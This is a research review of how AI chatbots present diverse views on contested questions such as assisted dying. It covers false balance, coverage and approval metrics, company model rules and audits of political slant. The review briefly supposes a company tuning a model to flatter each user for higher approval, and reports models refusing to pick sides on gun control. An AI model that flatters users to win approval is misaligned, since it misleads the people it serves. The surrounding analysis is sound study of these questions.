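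Under this model, people who already lean one way but know little about the issue also seem most at risk of hardening their views, because arguments for their own side are still new to them. The daughter could be one of them if she has just begun to favour a care home.

Biased assimilation has a promising remedy. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that telling people to be fair did little to reduce it, but asking them whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction worked much better. After listing several views, a chatbot could similarly ask readers whether an argument would convince them if it supported the other side. This would take more effort from the reader, so it seems better suited to someone exploring the debate on assisted dying than to someone who has to make a decision soon.

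### False balance

A list of views can mislead readers even without biased assimilation. Two opposed paragraphs of equal length can suggest that experts, or the public, are evenly divided when they aren't.

In experiments the psychologist Derek Koehler reported in 2016, all participants saw how many members of an expert panel took each side of an issue. Some also read comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments thought the experts agreed less, and in their ratings they distinguished less clearly between issues with a strong consensus and issues without one. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy on the high-consensus issues.

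The paired comments distorted these readers' impression even though they had the full count in front of them. Suppose nine out of ten specialists would say that the daughter's mother can't safely be alone at night. "Some specialists think she needs supervision, while others think she could manage" would be accurate but seriously misleading. Koehler's result suggests that adding the numbers would not fully correct the impression. It would be better to state the danger as a fact, with any real uncertainty, and list different views only on what the family should do about it.

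In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with AI summaries of online arguments. In their experiment, 144 people read simulated discussion threads about political topics. Prose summaries of the arguments made polarised threads seem more balanced than they were, and people's opinions changed less as a result.

Less opinion change can be good, since strangers' comments are often a poor reason to change one's mind and a calm summary could keep readers from being swayed by them. But those readers would be resisting the crowd because they had misjudged it, which would be harmful if the discussion contained good evidence for one side. The experiment tested summaries of other people's comments, whereas a chatbot's own answer on assisted dying gives readers no thread to compare it with. According to CHI 2026 map's *Narratives and Perspectives* (2026),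 a review of the study, GPT-4.5 generated the threads and the participants were American.

A false impression of balance could spread beyond the people who read the summary. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people who saw AI summaries wrote better comments but took less part in the discussion. Their comments also came to resemble the summaries. If millions of people learned about a debate from the same two-sided answer, many might describe it that way to others, and a third position would be harder to find.

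### Showing how much support each view has

Sorensen and colleagues propose remedying false balance by including each view's level of support or certainty in the model's answer. An answer on assisted dying could include the share of the public that supports each position. This would stop readers from assuming that two views are equally common because they get equal space.

Govers and colleagues tested something close to this remedy by showing some participants what percentage of commenters agreed and disagreed. Seeing these percentages made people conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did. Displaying support may therefore correct a false impression of balance but also push readers towards the popular view.

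Other experiments show that this push doesn't depend on the numbers being true. In *Polarizing Political Polls* (2023), people saw charts of public support for obscure policies and then gave their own opinions. The researchers had generated the levels of support at random, but people's opinions still moved towards them. When the charts gave separate figures for Democrats and Republicans, this could drive the two parties' supporters further apart. Showing separate figures for Catholics and humanists on assisted dying might have the same effect on those groups.

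Some evidence also favours showing people how much support each view has. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research by Braley and colleagues in which accurate displays of public opinion increased agreement between supporters of different parties. People often have mistaken beliefs about what their opponents think, and correcting these seems plainly good. But researchers could describe the same shift in opinion as "consensus" or as "conformity". Measuring opinion before and after can't show whether people moved because they had learned something relevant to the question, which is what matters.

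Conformity could eventually affect which views a list includes. Suppose that each time a chatbot shows the invented figures on assisted dying, a tenth of the people who hold less popular views switch to the most popular one. Support for legalisation with few conditions would rise from 38% to 44% after one round and 50% after two. The view that life is sacred would fall from 7% to 4.6% after four rounds, and an answer with a 5% threshold would then leave it out. Real people wouldn't switch so predictably, but if a designer surveys public opinion, shows the results to a large share of the public and then repeats the survey, the new results will partly reflect the effect of showing the old ones.

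Whether a chatbot should show how many people support a view depends on what that support is evidence of. Agreement among specialists about a medical risk is a good reason to believe them, so an answer should report it prominently. Popular support for a moral view is a much weaker reason to adopt it. A reader who wants to know what the public thinks about assisted dying should get the figures, with the population and date of the survey. For a reader who is undecided, the chatbot could give the arguments first and offer the figures afterwards, which might reduce the pressure to conform, though no experiment described here tested that order.

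Such figures are even less useful to the daughter. The share of families who choose a care home depends on what they can afford and what is available nearby, and their mothers' situations differ from her mother's. She could also use a number as the kind of easy way out that Krügel and colleagues describe, letting "most families choose this" settle the matter without thinking about her own family. If the chatbot is going to give her a number, the risk that someone in her mother's condition will fall again would be much more useful.

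## Surveys of whether people feel represented and approve

Most of the experiments so far measured how AI answers affect people's opinions. In two large American surveys, readers instead judged the answers. In one, they reported whether they could find their own view in an answer, and in the other, whether they approved of it.

### Whether readers find their own view

Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each considered three of 60 questions. Fifteen questions were about political subjects such as the death penalty and student debt. The other 45 were about everyday values, and one of them, "Should children look after parents in their old age?", is similar to the daughter's problem.

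For each question, participants wrote their own view and rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants. Software adapted from Polis then grouped people who had voted alike, and the researchers treated each group as holding one view. People approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so the groups' views differ but overlap.

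A view again counts as covered at an average rating of 4. For a model M and a question x with |W(x)| views in its window,

coverage(M, x) = (number of views that M's answer covers) / |W(x)|.

The model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all n questions:

OvertonScore(M) = (1/n) · Σ coverage(M, xᵢ).

OpenAI's o4-mini actually received the scores in the earlier gun-control example, 0.33 unweighted and about 0.66 weighted. The other seven models satisfied none of the six groups.

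Across all 60 questions, the models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Answers that satisfied just one group per question would have averaged 0.169. The researchers also counted a view as covered if any of the eight models had satisfied its holders, which raised the score to 0.687. So on average, the holders of nearly a third of the views on a question did not feel represented by any of the answers. But a single answer that combined all eight might not reach 0.687, because someone who felt represented by an answer that argued her side might feel less represented if it also argued the other side.

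Answers that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have had a weighted score of 0.524. Seven of the eight models scored lower than that, and DeepSeek V3 scored 0.530. So the models often failed to satisfy the most common view, as well as rarer ones. The researchers suggest that people who share a view don't always agree about whether an answer represents it, which makes it harder for a large group's average to reach 4.

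The unweighted score also depends heavily on tiny groups. About 60 people considered each question, and the software divided them into as many as 19 groups. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of the eight views and so scored 0.5. About four people, or 6.8% of the participants, held those four views, so each view must have belonged to roughly one person. Because the score depends on how finely the designer chooses to divide opinion, a judgment discussed earlier, the range of 0.35 to 0.41 is a rough guide to how much of American opinion the models leave out.

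The rating question is ambiguous for multi-perspective answers. A supporter of assisted dying who finds her view listed among five could rate the answer 5 because it includes her view, or 2 because most of the text disagrees with her. Fu and colleagues rewrote the automated judge's instructions for this reason, but the human participants saw only the original wording. Some low scores may come from readers who wanted the whole answer to reflect their view. The study also compared models rather than formats, so it can't show whether a list makes people feel better represented than a recommendation does.

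Coverage was higher on everyday values (0.37 to 0.49) than on politics (0.22 to 0.36). The researchers attribute the gap to political opinion being split into more groups, although the number of groups was only weakly related to coverage (r = −0.17). Among the models, DeepSeek V3 ranked last on the political questions and first on the others, while o4-mini ranked first on politics and second to last on the rest. Testing a chatbot only on political questions would therefore reveal little about how well it represents people who ask about family.

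### Predicted scores for newer models

An appendix adds three models that were new in late 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted how participants would have rated their answers, but no people rated them, and the predictions covered only the 15 political questions. o4-mini remained first with 0.362, while Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188.

The judge predicts each rating from what the participant wrote and how she rated other models' answers to the same question. In tests on the original models, its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the participant's other ratings was almost as accurate, with an error of 0.70.

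Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted scores, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. But they replaced one model's human ratings with predicted ones at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven, which makes agreement easier. If all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is about 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranks seventh on human scores and first on predicted scores. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68.

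The gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 is therefore too small to mean much. Gemini 3 Pro's low score may be real, but the judge's error for Claude (0.10) was large enough that people should rate Gemini's answers before anyone relies on that score.

### Approval from people who disagree

In the other survey, PARETO, Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 divisive issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They used a standard polling question to sort participants into two sides on each issue. For each issue, they adapted ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to angry on either side.

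Each question received eight answers of about 150 words. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick each wrote one with no instructions except on length and formatting. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and one balanced. Participants read one answer on each of four issues and said how strongly they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response".

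The researchers turned these ratings into scores from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"), with "agree" counting as 0.75. A score of 0.68 therefore means that the average rating was a little below "agree", not that 68% of people approved.

Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer by these scores. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval from the two sides. An answer is efficient, or on the Pareto frontier P(x), if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer y* is the efficient answer with the smallest gap between the sides:

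y* = the y in P(x) that minimises |s₁ − s₂|.

They call this point maximum equal approval. Suppose supporters and opponents of assisted dying both give a refusal an approval score of 0.40, while an answer presenting both cases gets 0.70 from supporters and 0.66 from opponents. Approval of the refusal is equal, but the refusal isn't efficient, because both sides prefer the other answer. If the only other options are one-sided arguments that score 0.80 with one side and 0.45 with the other, the answer presenting both cases is the neutral one.

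The table shows averages over the 20 issues. The last two columns show how often each kind of answer was efficient and how often it achieved maximum equal approval, in both cases compared only with the other seven kinds.

| Answer | Approval from conservatives | Approval from liberals | Efficient | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
| GPT, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
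| GPT, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, unprompted | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Claude, unprompted | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, unprompted | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| Llama, unprompted | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| Grok, unprompted | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |

People who disagree about an issue can evidently approve of the same answer. The clearest evidence for the balanced two-paragraph format comes from comparing GPT's balanced answers with its unprompted ones, since the model is the same. On a 100-point scale, conservatives rated the balanced answers eight points higher and liberals rated them three points lower. Comparisons with other models' answers mix the effect of the format with the effect of the model. On eight of the 20 issues, an unprompted answer achieved maximum equal approval rather than the balanced one, so the balanced format is not always the best.

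Four of the five models' unprompted answers pleased liberals more than conservatives. General distrust of AI among conservatives probably doesn't explain this, because the two sides rated the balanced answers almost equally. On school vouchers and hate speech, however, most models' answers pleased conservatives more. Grok looks even-handed on average, but its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation. On most issues, a different answer than Grok's would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less.

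### What balance costs, and what readers complain about

Participants approved of a balanced answer slightly less than one that took their own side. The average drop was below 10% for both conservatives and liberals, but conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving money from the police to social services.

Stray and colleagues attribute these large losses to disapproval of including the other side at all. Some comments support this explanation. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". This is the believer's objection again, applied to education policy rather than religion.

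Length may be another explanation. The one-sided answers had about 150 words to make their case, while the balanced answers had to fit both cases, an opening and a closing into the same length. A conservative reader of the balanced answer on abortion therefore saw the opposing argument and a much shorter version of her own. Testing a one-sided answer as short as her side's paragraph would show how much of the loss came from shortening her side's argument.

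Readers strongly disliked 4% of the balanced answers they saw, compared with 7% of the unprompted ones and 14% of the one-sided ones. An AI model sorted their comments by type of complaint. Among readers who disliked a balanced answer, 20% found it unclear or incoherent and 10% complained of false balance, compared with 10% and 6% of those who disliked an unprompted answer.

About 0.8% of all readers complained that balanced answers were unclear (20% of the 4% who disliked them), compared with about 0.7% for unprompted answers (10% of the 7% who disliked them). About 0.4% complained of false balance in each case. Stray and colleagues conclude that balanced answers attract both criticisms more often. That is true among people who disliked the answer, but fewer people disliked the balanced ones. On these figures, designers have little reason to avoid balanced answers for fear of either complaint.

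But the small number of complaints doesn't show that the answers gave readers an accurate impression of the evidence. In the experiments on false balance, readers misjudged how far experts agreed even when they were shown a count of the experts' opinions. PARETO also used questions of value rather than fact, where false balance is less likely to arise.

The most common complaints about balanced answers were oversimplification and one-sidedness, at 45% each. Earlier research on the "hostile media effect" similarly found that people with strong opinions tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them. A designer who receives complaints of bias from both sides can't tell from the complaints alone whether the answer is unfair to anyone.

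### Coverage, approval and perceived slant

A third approach is to ask people whether an answer favours a political party. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used it in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025). According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, people in the study compared pairs of answers and judged their slant towards Democrats or Republicans. A score near zero means an answer seems neutral.

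| | Coverage | Equal approval | Perceived slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judge | Whether the answer represents their own perspective | Whether they approve of it | Which party it favours |
| How the researchers divide people or answers | Groups that voted alike | Two sides of one issue | Democratic or Republican lean |
| What a perfect answer does | Satisfies every group | Pleases both sides equally, and as much as possible | Favours neither party |

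The three measures can rank the same answer differently. A refusal to discuss assisted dying has no obvious slant, but it covers no views and would probably please nobody. An answer can also include many views and still seem to prefer one. The model o4-mini had the best coverage on the political questions in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' survey, but it was the second most slanted model in Westwood and colleagues' ranking.

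Party slant would also be a poor guide on questions that cut across parties. Stray and colleagues found that participants' opinions on the death penalty and labour unions hardly followed the usual divide between liberals and conservatives. Most participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others. In the British debate on assisted dying, readers couldn't tell from a label such as "left" or "right" whether an answer had been fair to people who want better palliative care first.

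Coverage and approval differ most when an answer gets longer. Stray and colleagues object that adding views always improves coverage but can lower approval, because readers dislike a view or find the answer harder to read. Suppose an answer on assisted dying covers five of the six views in the invented survey. Adding the sixth, held by the 3% who think the law should stay out of it, raises coverage from 0.83 to 1, even if everyone else finds the answer worse.

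This objection is right about the formula but only partly right about the survey, where a view counts as covered only if its holders rate the answer 4 or higher on average. If the extra paragraph lowered one group's average from 4.1 to 3.9, the answer would gain one view and lose another, and its score would stay at 0.83. In an automated version that checks answers against a fixed list of views, the lower rating would not offset the added view.

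*DOCKET* (2026) compares models' critiques of proposed US federal rules with the public comments on those rules. It reports how well the critiques cover the comments, and also their precision, which is another name for the validity check described earlier. Precision discourages padding because a model that invents objections scores lower. But *DOCKET* does not claim that the public comments are right, so a model could score better by repeating a common mistake.

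Equal approval also has difficulties. In the invented survey, opponents of assisted dying are 20% of the public, but they would have as much influence on the neutral answer as all the supporters together. Stray and colleagues welcome this protection for minorities. They answer the criticism that treating unequal groups equally preserves the status quo by arguing that favouring one side would drive the other away and that people often disagree about which side has more power. These replies are reasonable when an issue has two main sides, but they don't address people who belong to neither, such as the 12% who are waiting for better palliative care. The definition can extend to three or more groups, although the survey tested only two.

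Both surveys may also make the models look better than they are in real use, because users often reveal what they think. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) split crowd responses into separate claims and found that models covered fewer of them when they were given the user's belief. In PARETO, participants approved less of answers to questions that revealed the writer's opinion than of answers to neutral questions. If the daughter writes that she feels guilty even thinking about a care home, a score based on neutral questions may overstate how many views she will see.

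### Why approval is not the same as respect

The surveys provide their best evidence on whether an answer includes the reader's view, which is one of four things that respecting diverse values could mean. They also provide some evidence on whether the answer states that view accurately, since people presumably object when an answer distorts what they believe. They provide much weaker evidence on the other two, whether an answer steers readers and whether it helps them decide.

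Neither survey could detect whether an answer steered people towards a position. PARETO's participants gave their position on an issue before reading the answer but weren't asked again afterwards, so an answer could have changed many people's positions without the data showing it. The effect of order is also unclear. The balanced answer put the "for" side first for half of the questions on each issue and the "against" side first for the other half, which keeps order from favouring one side overall. But each question had only one balanced answer, in one order, and Stray and colleagues report no comparison between the two orders. Their data are public, so somebody could roughly estimate whether a side got more approval when it came first.

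Poole-Dayan's project originally aimed to study whether order, space and wording favoured some views. She writes that the team put these questions aside because they first needed a valid measure of coverage. That was sensible, but a response with a high OvertonScore could still favour some views through order, space or wording.

Participants rated an answer that argued only for their own side as slightly fairer than a balanced one, by 2% or less. If people regard a one-sided argument as fair when they agree with it, a high fairness rating can't show that an answer treated the other side properly.

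Approval ratings also aren't a reason for a chatbot to give everyone the same answer. Suppose a company gave conservatives the conservative answer and liberals the liberal one. Going by PARETO's averages, approval would be 0.74 and 0.75, which is just as equal as the 0.68 and 0.69 for balanced answers and higher on both sides. A company that cared only about approval would therefore have a reason to flatter each user. Maximum equal approval excludes separate answers only because its definition requires one answer for both sides. Stray and colleagues justify that requirement by arguing that a society is better off with some sources of information that people on all sides trust. This is a good political argument, but it isn't based on the ratings.

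None of the seven statements in PARETO covered whether an answer helped anyone decide, and participants had no decision to make, since they read replies to somebody else's questions. Their comments offer a few hints. Among readers who liked a balanced answer, 7% said it encouraged them to think for themselves, compared with 3% for unprompted answers. But only 2% praised it for practical next steps, compared with 6%, and 9% for taking a reasoned position, compared with 20%. Because the balanced answers were written under instructions not to take a side, even that 9% suggests that the AI model sorted some comments wrongly. The pattern is still what one would expect if balanced answers leave more of the work of deciding to the reader.

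This omission may not matter much for a question about policy, because many readers want only to understand the debate, but it matters a great deal in the care-home case. The daughter might approve of a considerate list of views and still have no plan days later. She might also resent being told plainly that her mother wasn't safe at home, then be grateful for it a month later. Ratings collected straight after reading would favour the list.

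Both surveys recruited people in the United States through the same online platform, which limits how far the results extend. PARETO's participants were also mostly women and fairly young, with an average age of 40. Wu and Bodhwani suggest letting the set of reasonable views differ between groups. Neither survey did this, although the set could be quite different for similar questions in countries where families routinely care for the old at home. GPT-5.4 wrote every balanced answer from one-sided arguments it had also written, so the high approval was for carefully constructed texts. A chatbot that lists views in the middle of a conversation may do worse.

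Researchers could come closer to measuring respect by surveying people who have a decision to make. They could give some people a list of views and others a recommendation with reasons, then ask a month later what they did, whether they can explain the strongest case against their choice, and whether they would want the same kind of answer again. For the care-home question, they should also survey the mothers.

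## Company rules and audits of what AI models present

Survey participants rated answers that researchers had prepared. In ordinary use, the answers people read depend on the rules a company sets for its models and on how closely the models follow them. Companies publish some of these rules, and researchers have audited models by collecting thousands of answers and checking which views they contain and which side they favour.

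### When a model should take a side

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. On moral questions, such as the document's sample question "Should euthanasia be legal?", a model should generally present the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But it should call slavery and genocide wrong and give well-supported answers to factual questions. It should also answer plainly where no valid opposing view exists, for example by just saying yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

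This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates, the second in August 2026. The notes list changes on subjects such as teenage users and false premises in questions, but none to this rule.

OpenAI separates contested from settled questions mainly by giving examples. Its exception for slavery and genocide covers violations of fundamental human rights. Both sides of the assisted dying debate could appeal to this exception, supporters by citing a right to choose one's death and opponents by citing a right to life. OpenAI has rejected both claims by using euthanasia as its example of an open question.

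A model should also present the strongest arguments for each position and give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. These instructions can conflict. In the invented survey, 7% of people think assisted dying should be illegal because life is sacred. If space were divided by acceptance alone, their view would get about ten words of a 150-word answer, which is hardly enough for its strongest argument.

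The rules for personal questions are stricter. In one OpenAI example, a user asks whether to end a relationship, and the approved reply is to tell the user that only they can decide and ask when things began to change. OpenAI counts "Honestly? Yes" as a violation because it answers the question for the user. The example comes from a section on chatbots as companions. Users cannot override that section, though they can ask a model to drop its neutrality on moral questions. Read strictly, it would prevent a model from giving the daughter a recommendation about the care home even if she asked for one. But advising her is different from deciding for her, and she could give the model far more information than the user in the example did.

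OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a polarising subject as an agenda too, because refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". However, a business that builds a product on OpenAI's models may have them argue for one side, and its customers may not know.

OpenAI concedes that its released models do not yet fully follow these rules. What the rules require is also sometimes unclear. In one project, OpenAI asked people to rank four answers to the same prompt and had a reasoning model rank them according to the *Model Spec*. It warned that the model's ranking depended partly on which model was used, because the document is "inherently underspecified". OpenAI's evaluation of political bias, published in October 2025, is more specific. It checks whether a model states political opinions as its own, covers only one side, refuses without good reason, or dismisses or inflames the user's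 opinion.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in 2026, Claude should generally keep its opinions to itself where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and speak plainly where the evidence is clear. This is closer to a general test than OpenAI's examples are, although someone still has to judge who counts as informed. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* quotes some of the values the constitution lists for Claude to weigh, including "individual wellbeing" and "people's autonomy and right to self-determination", which could conflict in the case of the daughter's mother.

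To measure even-handedness, Anthropic gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides and compares the quality of the two responses. A model could score well by writing two equally good one-sided essays, so a high score doesn't show that it presents multiple perspectives in a single response. Anthropic therefore also records whether each response acknowledges the other side. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it described a simpler aim, that the model be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue.

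A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the models that the US government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. That December, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write both principles into their contracts. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

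The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma. OpenAI treats affirmative action, a related subject, as an open question, and its sample answer reports what supporters and critics argue. Such an answer would probably satisfy the order too, but a developer who wants federal contracts has more reason to look for slant in favor of DEI than for slant against it.

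### How much of the range models cover

Alignment training seems to push models towards two-sided answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, a 2024 analysis, tested versions of Llama 2, an early Meta model, on 434 short questions about controversial topics, collecting five answers to each. Before alignment, most answers supported either yes or no. After alignment, many more presented both sides, the five answers to each question were more alike, and the average answer was 11 times as long.

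The researchers found little sign that alignment had removed anything useful. But they relied on GPT-4 to judge usefulness and compared the aligned model only with the unaligned one. This method would miss any view that people hold but neither version mentioned.

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared the arguments models make with those people make. The researchers collected 1,039 short essays by invited writers from 195 New York Times debates, and 448 longer essays from 61 Boston Review forums. Models from five companies then wrote essays on the same questions. Another model identified each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped. Its overlap judgments agreed with those of two human annotators 93% of the time.

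Larger groups offer more chances for overlap, so the researchers calculated how many arguments would be unique in samples of equal size. For n arguments from which one draws a sample of m,

U = average of C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1),

where dᵢ is the number of other arguments that overlap with argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose nine people write essays and one other writer shares your argument. In a sample of five that includes you, the chance that nobody else makes your argument is C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70, or one half.

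In the New York Times debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique by this measure, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the debate over whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models produced the argument that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers made that argument.

Each of these essays had one main argument, so they don't show what a model would include in a list of views. In a second test that comes closer to this, Kim and colleagues asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible. The typical model covered between 50% and 55% of the distinct human arguments, and all five models together covered 73.9%. Together they produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. In the cleanliness debate,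 only one of the five models produced the argument that religious purification is a search for the sacred.

Depending on the model, between 40% and 52% of the arguments in these varied sets had no counterpart in the human essays. Those arguments could still be good ones, and some people may hold them. Each debate had only about five human writers, and a sixth might have made some of the same points. Editors also presumably chose writers who would disagree, so the essays may be more varied than essays by the same number of ordinary citizens. For both reasons, 50% is a rough estimate of how much of a debate a model can cover on request.

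The test also shows that balance between sides is a poor measure of the range of arguments. On debates with two clear sides, 49.6% of the essays in the models' varied sets supported the proposition, close to the human figure of 49.7%. An auditor who counted only the essays on each side would not have noticed that each model was missing about half of the arguments. An answer on assisted dying could likewise give supporters and opponents equal space but include only the most familiar reason on each side.

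Even when people and models made the same main argument, the models gave less varied reasons for it. Of the human writers' supporting points, 41.0% were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. The models' points were also more often general and hedged, while people's were more concrete. This falls short of Mill's standard of hearing a view in its most persuasive form. Evaluators designed to reflect human preferences favoured both the common arguments and the models' essays, so training on such preferences could narrow the range further.

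### Which way the answers lean

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested whether models lean towards one side when they have to choose. It asked models to pick one of two positions on 107 disputed issues, which were taken from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website and reworded neutrally. The five older models that answered the full set leaned towards the "pro" position on 57.7% to 78.8% of the issues.

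"Pro" here means agreeing with a proposition, which may be left-wing, right-wing or neither. The issues included whether golf is a sport and whether AI is beneficial for society, on which every model said yes every time. The lean could still matter for assisted dying, because a model that tends to agree might support both "assisted dying should be legal" and "assisted dying should remain a crime". Chatbots in the status quo study more often rejected new policies, so the lean isn't a general habit of saying yes.

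Claude Opus 4 refused to choose 83.3% of the time on gun control and 37.8% on legalising abortion. The refusals disappeared once the researchers added arguments to the prompt, even equal numbers for each side. A single argument could also reverse a model's answer. Given only criticism of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law every time. When the researchers added one argument in its favour, the model opposed it in only 6.7% of trials. A chatbot that searches the web may therefore take its stance from whichever pages it finds, whatever rule its developer has set.

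People often ask chatbots to write something for them rather than to state an opinion. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested this before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and social media captions, and worded each combination in a neutral, a positive and a negative way. Six models received all the prompts, for a total of

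107 × 77 × 3 × 6 = 148,302 requests.

Another model labelled each text from entirely for the proposal to entirely against it. The researchers converted the labels to scores from +2 to −2 and compared the models' average positions with those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents Grok as the exception because its texts differed most from the other models' on migration, crime and gender. With neutral wording, most of GPT's texts were balanced or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 proposals, while most of Grok's gave only the supporting side on 50. All six models came numerically closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party, but no difference between parties was statistically significant. Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the centre-right party of the prime minister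 at the time.

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | 1.22 | −0.03 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | 1.36 | 0.54 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | 0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | 1.92 | 0.79 |

Grok took the more conservative position on both gender proposals. The other models, on average, supported both, although the proposals point in opposite political directions. They also wrote mostly in favour of banning burqas. This looks more like the tendency to agree found by Triedman and Shmatikov than like moderation. A model that goes along with proposals from both the left and the right will have an average score near the middle.

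The prompts may have encouraged this. In the paper's example, the "neutral" request is for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is already one side of the debate. No model wrote mostly against any proposal under this wording, and Bruinsma and colleagues acknowledge that the wording and choice of proposals may partly explain this. They have not yet finished checking the automatic labels against human judgments.

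### Whether the political centre is neutral

The Swedish audit measures the distance between a model and a party as

D = (1/97) · Σ |bᵢ − pᵢ|,

where bᵢ is the model's average position on proposal i, pᵢ is the party's, and 97 is the number of proposals on which all the parties had a recorded position. Parties could agree or disagree, completely or not, which gives them scores of +2, +1, −1 or −2, but never 0.

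This creates a problem for balanced texts. If a model scored 0 on everything, its distance from a party would be 1 plus the share of proposals on which the party held its position "completely". That distance would be 1.5 for a party that did so on half the proposals and 1.75 for one that did so on three quarters. The model would therefore seem closest to the least emphatic party, whatever that party believed. Most of GPT's texts were balanced, so its distances, which run from 1.52 to 1.78, probably reflect how strongly the parties expressed themselves as much as any lean in the model.

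A model can also differ from other models without being far from the political centre. Three Swedish parties completely supported a third legal gender, one opposed it and four completely opposed it. Their average position was (3 × 2 − 1 − 4 × 2) / 8, or about −0.38. Grok's score of −0.46 was close to that, while the other models' average of 0.83 was far from it.

The political centre also differs between countries. Bruinsma and colleagues report that in a similar test in the United States, every model leaned towards the Democrats rather than the Republicans. They suggest that Sweden is generally further left, so texts with a similar outlook would seem moderate there and left-wing in America. This is plausible, but the two studies used different texts, and comparing a model with eight parties is quite different from comparing it with two.

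An answer is therefore not neutral just because it falls in the middle of a country's politics. The middle depends on where that country's parties stand at the time, and parties change. The Social Democrats, for example, have moved to the right on crime and defence. A model that followed the national centre on assisted dying could give different answers in Belgium and Britain, as would one with a status quo bias. Those answers might fairly summarise what each country thinks, but that would be a strange basis for an opinion on whether assisted dying is right.

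An average position doesn't measure whether each answer gives multiple perspectives. A score near 0 could come from texts that each give both sides, or from equal numbers of one-sided texts for and against. Someone who reads a single text would see both sides only in the first case. An auditor should report how many texts include more than one view, as the Swedish study does with its labels, and then check which views those are.

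None of this shows how the texts affect readers. Bruinsma says in the university's announcement that the team examined the models "in isolation", without the earlier conversations that can shape a chatbot's answers, and that it still plans to study how the answers affect voting. Some readers may reject a slanted text but be persuaded by a balanced one. In the *DeliberationBench* experiment, six models, including an earlier version of Grok, had very similar effects on people's opinions about policy. The differences an audit finds between models may therefore affect readers less than they seem to, at least in conversation. Researchers could test this by asking voters for their opinions before and after they read texts from the audit.

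### Both sides, then a choice

Models can also discuss several values and then recommend a course of action, as in the clinical study *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*. A language model drafted cases based on ones in the clinical literature, and physicians reviewed 110 of these drafts, rejecting 60 and editing about half of the rest. In each of the remaining 50, a doctor could reasonably choose either of two options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go home. Each case set at least two of four values against each other: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice. Twelve models advised on every case ten times, and 25 American physicians advised on each case once.

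Average coverage of the values on both sides was 0.86, but a measure of how much of the text dealt with those values was 0.61. The researchers suspect that models gave more space to the side they chose. In 82% of cases, the median model made the same choice in at least nine of its ten answers. The physicians were much more divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option had more than 70% support.

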